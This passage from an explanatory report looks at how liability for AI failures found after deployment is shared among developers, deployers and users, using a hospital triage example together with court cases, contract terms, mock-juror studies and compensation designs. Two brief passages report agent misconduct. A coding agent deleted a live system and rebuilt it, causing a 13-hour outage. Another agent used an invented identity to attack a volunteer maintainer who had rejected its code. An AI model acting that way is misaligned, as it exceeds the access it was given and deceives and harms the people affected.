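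The applicants have had trouble getting evidence from Workday, the vendor. Strydom reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over applicants' data, because the data belongs to the employers and is in accounts that Workday may not freely enter. Workday can also keep its bias tests of one feature confidential, because its lawyers used them to give legal advice. According to Workday, the data the applicants did obtain includes no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The employers have the missing records, which is a good argument for giving them the duty to look for and explain such failures.

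But someone rejected by 100 employers can hardly sue them all, and few of those employers would have enough cases on their own to reveal a pattern. Many applicants do not know that an employer used AI, which experts cite as one reason there are few lawsuits.

State laws are increasing the legal exposure of both employers and AI vendors. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). California's regulations of October 2025 count a company as an employer's agent if it carries out a traditional hiring function for the employer, including through automated decisions.

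### How contracts move the loss

Whoever pays the injured person first may not bear the cost in the end. The contract between the developer and the deployer can shift it in several ways:

- A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, often to a year's fees.
- An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party for certain losses, such as claims by patients. It can protect either side.
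- A warranty is a promise that the product will work as described, sometimes only for a fixed period. A 90-day warranty runs out long before month seven.
- A disclaimer states what the supplier does not promise, such as accuracy.

Such terms appear in AI contracts. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 limited each side's liability, with exceptions, to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid quoted a contract in which a facial recognition supplier disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Chang writes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than 10,000 business customers, and regards this as the proper way to divide the cost. He gives no figures on who ends up paying. Companies usually keep negotiated contracts confidential, so it is hard to know how often customers win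 protection against late failures.

Suppose that the hospital pays the software firm $60,000 a year. A patient whom the tool scored too low suffers a permanent disability, and the hospital pays $1 million in compensation. It spends another $150,000 on reviewing old records, so its total loss is $1.15 million. If the firm accepts that its tool was at fault, the split depends on the contract:

| Contract term | Firm pays | Hospital bears | Hospital's share |
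|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees on all losses | $60,000 | $1,090,000 | 95% |
| Indemnity for patients' claims, up to three years' fees | $180,000 | $970,000 | 84% |
| 90-day warranty as the only remedy | $0 | $1,150,000 | 100% |
| Indemnity for patients' claims, without a limit | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | 13% |

A cap on the firm's liability binds the hospital but not the patient, who never signed the contract. The patient may be able to sue the firm for the full amount, and under the EU's revised product-liability rules a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the person injured. But if the hospital has promised to indemnify the firm against claims arising from use of the tool, the firm may try to make the hospital pay.

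Caps also affect whether anyone fixes the fault. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, the software firm could spend $1 million a year to cut the harm at each hospital from $100,000 to $20,000. With a cap of $60,000 per hospital, the firm would owe $6 million a year without the fix and $2 million with it, so the fix would still be worth making. With a cap of $10,000, the firm would owe $1 million either way and save nothing by making the fix. Without it, the hospitals would bear the other $9 million.

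### Small deployers

The strongest objection to deployer ownership is that many deployers cannot do what it requires. Suppose a rural hospital sees one seriously ill patient a month who needs an interpreter. By the end of month seven, the faulty tool would have missed about two of the seven on average. But a tool without the fault, which misses one seriously ill patient in ten, would miss two or more of the seven about 15% of the time. Even a diligent manager could not tell from these records whether the tool was faulty.

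Small organisations are also short of staff for this work. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when they need to show who reviews the system, who can intervene and what happened when it behaved abnormally. It adds that most mid-sized companies have rules on keeping records but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system. More staff would not give the hospital access to the model either, and a hospital that must pay for faults still cannot find one that its own data is too limited to reveal.

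Supporters of deployer ownership reply that nobody has to buy a system they cannot monitor. Before signing, a hospital can ask for test results by patient group, notice of every model change and the right to have an outsider examine the tool. If the firm refuses, the hospital can keep using nurses for triage. Small hospitals can also buy as a group and pool their results, which would solve the problem of each having too few cases. Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of AI agents uneconomic. On this view, an emergency department should not use a triage tool that it can afford only if nobody checks it.

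The reply works best for a separate product that a hospital is considering for the first time. It works less well when a supplier adds AI to software that the customer already depends on. Many employers were already using Workday's platform when, in 2024, the company bought HiredScore, whose features are now part of the *Mobley* case. An employer can leave such a feature off if the supplier allows it, but a hospital cannot easily replace its whole records system to avoid one score. Refusal can also harm patients. If the triage tool does shorten waits, the hospitals least able to monitor it may also be the ones that most need it.

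## The case that the person using the system is the last check

On this third view, the person who acts on the output should be responsible for the decision, because the companies and the hospital's managers made their choices long before the patient arrived. Even if a hospital cannot monitor its triage tool, the nurse at the desk can see that a patient has gone grey or is clutching his chest, which the typed notes may not mention, and can overrule a low score before it causes harm. The EU's AI Act partly relies on the same idea when it requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

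The view also suits vendors, who can argue that they sell advice and that a professional makes the decision. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people in the US and UK, most of them clinicians and researchers who work with AI in radiology. Almost all thought the clinician who uses a tool bears final responsibility for what happens to the patient, and they usually meant whoever had signed the report or acted on it. Some gave the law or their duty to patients as the reason. Others observed that vendors were unwilling to take responsibility.

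### The treating clinician's duty

Before medicine used AI, it already treated the doctor as the last check. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the US and Germany, a patient who sues a doctor must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. The test for a breach is roughly whether a competent doctor could have made the same decision in the same circumstances. Advice from software is one of those circumstances, so following it may be reasonable, but the doctor still has to justify the decision. Giubilini suggests in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that talk of AI "responsibility gaps" reveals more about obligations that health professionals already had than about AI.

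At least one hospital has written the rule down for AI. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*, a case study from Shenzhen, sets out a policy under which treating clinicians keep "ultimate responsibility" for the final decision. A clinician who overrides a correct recommendation or skips the mandatory verification is liable for any resulting harm. The developers are liable for insufficient training data, proven design flaws, and known errors that they fail to correct after being notified. If the software and the clinician were both wrong, hospital administrators, the developer and independent experts review the case and divide the liability. The interpreter fault would probably go to this review, at least until somebody proved a design flaw, because the nurses accepted the triage tool's low scores.

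Patients seem to want a clinician to be responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it," said one patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. The physicians in that study agreed that they remain responsible, but pointed out that they do not control how the systems work.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians who use AI

In US malpractice trials, a jury often decides whether a doctor's choice was reasonable. In March 2020, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how potential jurors might do this (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). They recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which a hospital's AI system recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The recommended dose is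 either standard or five times as high, the doctor either accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no lay juries in these cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings in the table mean a more reasonable decision and so a lower risk of liability.

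| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. Among US adults in 2020, accepting that advice raised the rating by 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect. By 2023 the difference had shrunk to about 0.44 standard deviations, for reasons that are unclear. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting it made only a small difference in 2020 (0.31 standard deviations) and no significant difference in the later groups.

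Radiologists face a similar penalty for disagreeing. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said that a radiologist in that position could be worse off than one who missed it without using AI. Mock jurors judged radiologists less harshly when told how often the AI made errors, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

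Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work matters, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. Of the participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 75% sided with the patient, compared with 53% of those told that the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI.

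An independent first look therefore seems to protect the clinician, and it is probably a better check too. But a nurse who scored every arrival before looking at the tool's score would lose most of the time the tool was supposed to save. AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, adds that nobody knows whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the problem, as the triage tool did.

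These results challenge the view that the user is the last check. The check only works if people are willing to overrule the software, yet mock jurors judged doctors most harshly for overruling standard advice that turned out to be right. A clinician who worries about being sued has a reason to go along with the output. Disagreement can also create work. A British radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues about a case in which the radiologist ruled out a brain bleed reported by the AI. The treating physician insisted on a second opinion, in the middle of the night, from a specialist at another hospital.

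Stories like these leave out much of a real lawsuit. Participants heard no expert witnesses, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. Both chemotherapy studies used a single story about a cancer patient, and Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost half of their US participants, mainly because they failed attention checks or did not finish. More importantly for late failures, participants judged only the doctor and did not have to divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developer. They also judged a single error, whereas the interpreter fault is a repeated one. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a similar study about a legal decision, warns that people might judge repeated errors differently.

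### Does responsibility make people check more carefully?

Supporters of this view can reply that people are more careful when they know they will answer for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this on 96 licensed physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answer. The researchers told one group that physicians bore full responsibility and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group received reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and a control group received no such instructions.

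Physicians given full responsibility got 59.6% of the diagnoses right, almost the same as the 59.2% in the control group. Those given equal responsibility got 49.6% right, although the difference could be due to chance. The group with reminders did best, at 71.7%.

The experiment had only 24 physicians in each group and no real patients, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from full responsibility. But it suggests that the design of the work matters more than a general statement about who is to blame. Even the reminders might not have exposed the interpreter fault, since they depend on the user forming a separate opinion and noticing that it differs from the AI's. The physicians who received the reminders also changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so some of the improvement may have come from accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice.

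### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what happens when an automated system fails and the nearest human takes the blame, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing some of the force of a crash.

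Ganesh and colleagues consider this a real risk in radiology. Their interviewees accepted final responsibility for patients but could not agree on who should check a tool's performance over time, and many said staff lacked the training to use AI properly. Some clinicians already expect to take the blame. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one said "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know" about a hypothetical suicide after a psychiatrist had trusted the machine.

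Evidence that other people think this way is mixed. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a study protocol on AI in facial surgery, cites surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often held developers and institutions responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less when both it and a human driver had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. In the chemotherapy studies, US participants were fairly lenient towards doctors who had followed bad advice.

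Late failures are harder for the user to catch, because the evidence is a pattern across patients and the user sees one patient at a time. If 20 nurses share the triage work in the example, each sees about one seriously ill patient a month who needs an interpreter. That is as few as the small rural hospital saw, and too few to reveal the fault. A nurse would also have to find out what happened to those patients, who may have come back during someone else's shift or gone to another hospital.

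Reviewers who investigate later can put all 42 missed patients in one list, and each record may show that a nurse accepted the score. Every case in that list looks like an obvious mistake, but on the day the nurse saw one low score among many, most of which were right.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

Companies can also argue in their defence that users are able to check the output. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), rejected that defence in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. In January a search for a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam" had produced a summary describing the firm as known for dubious business practices. The AI had confused it with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. The publisher and a related company complained in February, but the court found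 that Google had still not compared the summary with its sources.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a company normally remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. The summary made sense on its own and contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page. The tribunal in the Air Canada case had reasoned similarly.

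The ruling is a temporary injunction from one court. Google says it is not final and still maintains that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The company was set to appeal in mid-June, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) lists three other German decisions that point the same way and concludes that companies now own whatever their generative systems tell the public. But *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, describes a Berlin decision of 1 June that went the other way in a trademark and unfair-competition case. The Berlin judges thought that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites.

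Google both builds and runs its summaries, so the Munich judges did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. Their reasoning applies only partly to a hospital. A triage nurse, unlike someone searching the web, has training and a professional duty to assess the patient, and a software firm can warn nurses that its scores may be wrong. But the point about usefulness still applies, because a hospital that buys a tool to save nurses' time cannot reasonably expect them to redo all of its work.

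### Which duties a user can carry

A nurse can look for failures among the patients she treats and report scores that seem wrong, but the reports help only if somebody reads them. The hospital cannot expect her to compare miss rates between groups of patients. A nurse did find the interpreter fault, but she did so by reviewing records months later, which takes time and access that triage staff rarely have. If the hospital wants nurses to do this kind of review, it has to make the work part of someone's job.

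She can explain why she accepted or overruled a particular score, especially if she noted the reason at the time, but not why the tool produced it. She can repair an error for one patient by moving that patient up the queue and correcting the record, but she cannot change the tool.

Of the duties that could be placed on the user, paying for the harm is the hardest to justify. A nurse who leaves an obviously ill patient waiting because the tool gave a low score has been careless, even if the tool was faulty, and should answer for that. But if nothing about the patient contradicted the score, making her pay would punish her for a fault she could not see or correct. It would also give the software firm and the hospital less reason to look for the fault.

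## The case for shared ownership

A nurse cannot correct the triage tool, the hospital cannot inspect the model, and neither company sees what happens to the patients. Supporters of shared ownership conclude that no single party can carry all four duties, so the parties should divide them. Reed and colleagues suggest dividing them according to how much each party contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have done to prevent the harm.

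### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. The triage tool would be an example if nurses wrote short notes, the software firm chose a cut-off that suited longer ones, and the model company's update made the model more sensitive to length. Each contribution would look minor, and each party could blame the others.

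A responsibility gap arises when nobody had enough control over a machine to answer for what it did. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines, which an operator can control because the manual describes how they will behave. The operator therefore answers for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer does. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because its behaviour comes partly from experience that neither the operator nor the manufacturer chose.

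Matthias imagines an office-tower lift that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings by then. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

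In a problem of many hands, people's choices caused the harm, but too many people were involved to single one out. Investigators can still work out how much each person contributed. In a responsibility gap, no person's choice accounts for the harm, so investigators will find nobody to blame and can only decide who should cover the cost.

The interpreter fault looks much more like a problem of many hands. The triage tool does not learn from the patients it scores, and people at the two companies decide when it changes. Hilbert doubts that any current system has a true gap, because people chose its goal, its training data and its setting. The same argument can be made even about the lift, because somebody decided that it should minimise overall waiting time, which allows a very long wait for one person.

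*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think responsibility gaps cannot be closed, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with them. Between them are people who want to redesign the institutions. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that the structure of organisations causes many of their disasters and that people can change it. He would name overseers in advance to watch for defects in how the organisation works and to correct them or recommend corrections. If the overseers neglect this, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the harm.

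Thompson also rejects two common excuses. The first is that the harm would have happened anyway. If the firm's cut-off and the model company's update were each enough to cause the interpreter fault, both companies could say this, and accepting it would excuse them both. The second is that managers did not foresee the exact mistake. The hospital's managers may not have thought about short notes, but they should have known that a tool can work worse for some groups of patients.

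*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) likewise treats a responsibility gap as a property of how a group makes decisions. A gap exists when nobody is "counterfactually" responsible, meaning roughly that nobody could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. There is no such gap if a hospital can switch the tool off at any time and receives the figures it needs to decide when.

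Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *No One to Blame*. They argue that some arrangements leave nobody who could answer for a system, however hard people try. In their main example, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, attacked a volunteer who maintained a software project after he rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. But Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible if people change the arrangement, which is close to what Thompson recommends. In the triage case, every party is already identifiable and under contract.

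### How far each party can see

The parties have to know who the others are to divide the duties. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that a company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further along, but may know nothing beyond that. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". The hospital knows the software firm and may know that the firm rents a model, but probably not whose computers the model runs on or who labelled its training data. Cen and colleagues found about 9,700 organisations in public documents about the AI industry, and those documents leave out private deals.

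Cobbe and colleagues conclude that, because of the horizon, often nobody knows enough to assess a system's risks in advance. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that companies add to a language model. Several companies in a chain can each add their own, and each sees only what it wrote. If the model company had told its model to treat brief messages as less serious, neither the software firm nor the hospital would have known.

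Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers could check who their customers are, as financial firms do, and that companies could track the data flowing between them. They do not expect this to solve the problem easily. Even after someone notices a fault, its source is difficult to find. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, write that AI supply chains lack the usual practices for identifying, isolating and easily correcting faults.

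Many people who build AI do not follow its effects as far as they could. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 of them in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants acknowledged that AI could do harm but almost always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it. One engineer who built translation demos expected the next engineer to know about bias and believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a virtual-reality company worked much closer to the users but was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

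Another participant had built a system at a customer's site, but the company could not follow up with everyone, so the participant could not find out what the customer did with it after the prototype phase, when late failures appear.

Widder and Nafus recruited some participants through existing contacts, and all but one of the participants were men, so the group may not represent the industry. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT. Still, they show that attitudes can change with circumstances. Participants paid more attention to harm when they knew the customer or feared for their reputation, and one company cancelled a customer's contract after the press reported how the customer was using the company's software.

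### Assigning each duty before release

A responsibility matrix is a table, agreed before release, that lists each task and names one party to do it. It extends Liu's proposal to settle in advance who responds first to each kind of problem. One for the triage tool might look like this:

| Task | Owner | Who has to help |
|---|---|---|
| Compare missed cases by patient group every month | Hospital | Software firm pools results from all its customers |
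| Give 30 days' notice of any model change | Model company | Software firm passes the notice on |
| Retest the tool after each change | Software firm | Hospital supplies recent cases |
| Explain a suspected fault within two weeks | Software firm | Model company answers questions about the model |
| Correct the cut-off | Software firm | Hospital adds manual checks in the meantime |
| Switch the tool off if it seems unsafe | Hospital | Nurses report scores that look wrong |
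| Tell affected patients and correct their records | Hospital | Software firm lists the affected scores |

This matrix could have exposed the interpreter fault early. If 100 hospitals had the same fault from the start, their pooled figures would have shown it in the first month. If the model company's change caused the fault instead, the firm's retest in month four could have caught it.

The weak point is the promise to give notice of model changes. The hospital has no contract with the model company, so the software firm has to obtain that promise. Cobbe and colleagues report that large AI providers usually offer smaller customers standard terms and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service when they like. The firm may therefore be unable to get the promise, and two other rows depend on it.

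A matrix also covers only the tasks somebody thought of. In December 2025, Amazon gave its coding agent Kiro a fault to fix in one of its cloud services. According to Medsker and Virmani, writing in AI Matters (2026), a newsletter for AI researchers, the agent deleted the live system and rebuilt it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, but had never extended the rule to AI agents. The company blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. A good matrix would name an owner for anything not on the list, and the parties would revise it whenever the system or its use changed.

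### Dividing the cost of the harm

The matrix does not settle who pays when a patient is injured. The simplest addition is several liability, under which each party owes only its own share of the loss, though someone then has to work out the shares.

One method, Hilbert's layered-intent proposal, divides the human choices behind an AI system into five layers: choosing the system's goal, training it, deploying it, using it, and taking care once it is running. A court then asks which choices each party made, whether those choices caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the blame that party bears. The more specifically a party's choices shaped the harmful output, the larger its share.

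In the triage case, the software firm chose the cut-off that decides who counts as urgent, so it might bear 60%. The hospital chose to rely on the tool for patients who use interpreters without checking their results separately, so it might bear 30%. That leaves 10% for the model company, which built a general model and did not decide how to rank patients. But Hilbert gives no formula, and another court could plausibly choose 40/40/20. The proposal is also least developed for late failures. It assigns care after deployment mainly to users and operators, and Hilbert lists each party's duties in that period among the gaps that need clearer rules.

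Joint and several liability protects the patient from this argument. The patient can recover the whole loss from any liable party, which then has to collect the others' shares. Hilbert would use it where nobody can separate the contributions. Similarly, under Superfund, the US law on toxic waste sites, a polluter that wants to pay for only part of the clean-up has to show that its part is separate.

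The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also uses joint and several liability. When two or more businesses are liable under it for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and national law governs how the businesses then divide the cost among themselves. A business cannot reduce what it owes because a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm. The software firm could therefore owe a patient the whole loss even if the nurses' short notes were part of the cause.

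Whether a hospital that only uses the tool is jointly liable with the companies depends on national negligence law. The directive also makes an exception for small suppliers, under which a manufacturer that builds a micro or small enterprise's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that enterprise. The model company in the triage case is too big to qualify.

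### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. The best-known model is the US vaccine injury programme, which Congress created in 1986 and finances with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. An official table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must begin. If an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows otherwise. Hilbert suggests this programme as one model for AI, along with the shared insurance that US nuclear operators must buy.

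The approach suits a true responsibility gap. Matthias notes that when nobody is at fault for an accident, society already spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. The approach also suits cases where the cause is uncertain. Hilbert reports that about 60% of the vaccine programme's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

That is good for claimants, but such a settlement doesn't identify what caused the harm, so a patient could receive money from an AI fund while the triage tool kept giving the same wrong scores. The table would also be hard to write. Officials could presume that the tool caused the harm if a patient with a low score collapsed within 48 hours, but they could not list an injury that nobody had yet connected with triage software.

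### One loss under each design

Suppose the interpreter fault causes a patient a $1 million loss, and a court assigns 60% of the blame to the software firm, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the model company. The table shows who finally bears the loss if everyone can pay, and if the software firm is bankrupt and uninsured. Under joint and several liability, the result after a bankruptcy depends on whether the other two parties must share the software firm's unpaid $600,000 or the one the patient sued must cover all of it.

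| Design | Patient receives | Software firm pays | Hospital pays | Model company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone can pay** | | | | |
| Matrix with several liability | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| No-fault fund | $1,000,000 | Levy only | Levy only | Levy only |
| **Software firm is bankrupt** | | | | |
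| Matrix with several liability | $400,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, shortfall shared 3 to 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| Joint and several, patient sues hospital | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, patient sues model company | $1,000,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| No-fault fund | $1,000,000 | $0 | Levy only | Levy only |

When everyone can pay, several liability and joint liability lead to the same final bill, but different people have to collect the money. Under several liability, the patient has to pursue three organisations, including one they may never have heard of. Under joint liability, the patient sues the hospital, which then has to recover $700,000 from the companies. A contract can limit how much it recovers. If the software firm had capped its liability at a year's fees, as in the earlier example, the hospital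 would recover only $60,000 of the firm's $600,000 share.

The fund row is based on the fund paying in full, which it may not do. The vaccine programme, for example, limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000. Countries can also combine the designs, and the European directive allows them to use compensation schemes for people who receive nothing because the liable businesses are insolvent.

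### Objections and answers

Joint liability can fall on the richest party, because a patient's lawyer has a strong incentive to sue whoever is most able to pay. In the table, a model company with 10% of the blame can bear 70% of the loss. If this happened often, the company might raise its prices for everyone or stop renting its model to small firms.

Defenders answer that somebody has to bear the risk of the firm's bankruptcy, and the patient had no say in choosing the firm. The model company chose to do business with it and could have required it to carry insurance. Requiring insurance would be a real change, since Cobbe and colleagues report that AI providers typically run few checks on their customers. But providers that can dictate their other terms can probably insist on insurance too. Many US states have compromised by applying joint liability only to parties above a certain share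 of the blame, often half. In this example, that rule would again leave the patient with $400,000.

Funds have a different weakness. They can remove a firm's reason to prevent harm. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, the software firm could spend $1 million a year on a correction that would prevent $8 million of harm. Suppose a national fund covers every triage tool and charges the same levy per patient scored, and this firm's tool scores a tenth of the patients. The correction would save the fund $8 million but reduce the firm's levy by only $800,000, so the firm would lose money by making it.

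The usual remedy is to vary the levy with each company's record, as insurers do with premiums. If half of the levy depended on a company's own claims, the same correction would save the company $4.4 million. Hilbert also sees funds as an addition to liability for fault, not a replacement, so a careless company could still face a lawsuit. Both remedies work only if somebody notices the harm. Patients who do not know that software scored them will not claim from a fund, so the company's record will stay good even if the software harmed them.

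Thompson warns that sharing responsibility among everyone can also make it likely that no one will act. There is evidence from medicine that two recipients of a warning act on it less reliably than one. Most of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed thought a task belonged to somebody else, rather than refusing to do it.

Defenders reply that this danger comes from giving several parties the same task, whereas a matrix gives each task to one party. This is reasonable as long as somebody notices when an owner stops doing the work. Thompson's overseers would watch for this inside an organisation, where a board can appoint them. No single board governs the hospital and both companies, so the hospital would have to require an overseer in its contracts, or a regulator would have to provide one.

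Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, and admits the two can conflict. The hospital's head of nursing would know how staff take notes through an interpreter, but might report to the managers who bought the tool. An outside auditor would be freer to criticise but might never think to ask about the notes. Either could compare only the outcomes the hospital had on record, and some patients whom the tool scored too low had given up waiting and gone elsewhere.

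## What medicine learned from patients lost to follow-up

Whoever owns a late failure must first find it, and the people it harmed may be the ones who never came back. Medical researchers who searched for patients lost to follow-up got conflicting results. Many of these patients had died in some studies, while in others they had done about as well as the other patients. Most of those in the second group of studies had forgotten to return a questionnaire.

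### When missing patients distort a result

A clinic can lose track of many patients and still report the right death rate. Suppose it treats 1,000 people, loses track of 300 and finds that 5% of the remaining 700 have died. That 5% figure is correct for the whole group if 5% of the missing patients have also died, but if 20% of them have, the true death rate is 9.5%.

Egger and colleagues, who studied HIV treatment programmes in Africa, correct for this with a weighted average, in which r is the proportion of patients lost:

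*Corrected mortality = (1 − r) × mortality among those retained + r × mortality among those lost*

A clinic that counts deaths only among retained patients therefore gets its mortality rate wrong by r times the difference in mortality between lost and retained patients. In the example, the error is 0.3 × 15 percentage points, or 4.5 points. The error is zero if no patients are lost, or if lost patients die at the same rate as retained ones. A clinic can get r and the mortality among retained patients from its own records. To learn the mortality among lost patients, it has to look for them or borrow an estimate from similar clinics that did.

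### The search for HIV patients in western Kenya

*Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) studied two clinics in a large Kenyan programme. The clinics enrolled 8,977 adults between January 2005 and January 2007, and 3,624 of them dropped out. The study defined dropouts broadly, to include anyone the programme went looking for after a missed appointment.

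At enrolment, staff filled in a card with each patient's contact details and a map to their home. Outreach workers used these cards to look for 1,143 of the dropouts and found out whether 621 of them were alive or dead. Of the 621, 124 had died, an estimated mortality of 20.0%. Among the 5,353 patients who stayed in care, 126 had died, an estimated mortality of 2.2%.

The programme's ordinary records put mortality after one year at 1.7%. This is lower even than the figure for patients who stayed, because the usual calculation counts the time that lost patients spent in care but none of their later deaths. The proportion lost was 40.4% (Egger and colleagues print 40.5%, which leads to the same answer), so the formula gives:

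*(0.596 × 2.2%) + (0.404 × 20.0%) = 1.3% + 8.1% = 9.4%*

Mortality was therefore more than five times as high as the records suggested.

A clinic that finds some of its missing patients can still underestimate deaths if it counts those patients wrongly. When Yiannoutsos and colleagues added only the newly discovered deaths to the records, the estimated death rate rose only to 2.8%. That method in effect assumes that all 3,003 dropouts who weren't found were alive. The 621 dropouts the workers found have to represent all 3,624, so each should count about six times. Two ways of weighting them like this gave estimates of 9.2% and 9.9%.

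The correction assumes that the dropouts the workers found were typical of those they didn't find. But the workers had not chosen whom to look for at random, and the patients they didn't find could have died at a higher rate. Egger and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with higher mortality among the lost patients. Overall mortality would be 11.4% if 25% of them had died, and 13.5% if 30% had. The missing patients could also have died at a lower rate, but even if the 3,003 had died at the same low rate as patients who stayed in care, overall mortality would be about 3.5%, twice the recorded figure.

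Yiannoutsos and colleagues cite evidence from Côte d'Ivoire suggesting that the hardest patients to find are the most likely to be dead. Researchers there searched for dropouts in several rounds, each more thorough than the last. Estimated mortality rose from 10.5% when they could account for 59% of the dropouts to 12.9% at 64% and 19.6% at 81%.

The Kenyan dropouts were sicker than the other patients when they enrolled. Their median count of the immune cells that HIV destroys was 162 per unit of blood, against 201 for the others. Yiannoutsos and colleagues warn against using such measurements to estimate the missing deaths without sending anyone to look for the patients, because what staff measured before a patient left cannot fully explain the difference in survival afterwards.

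### How far the correction can be trusted

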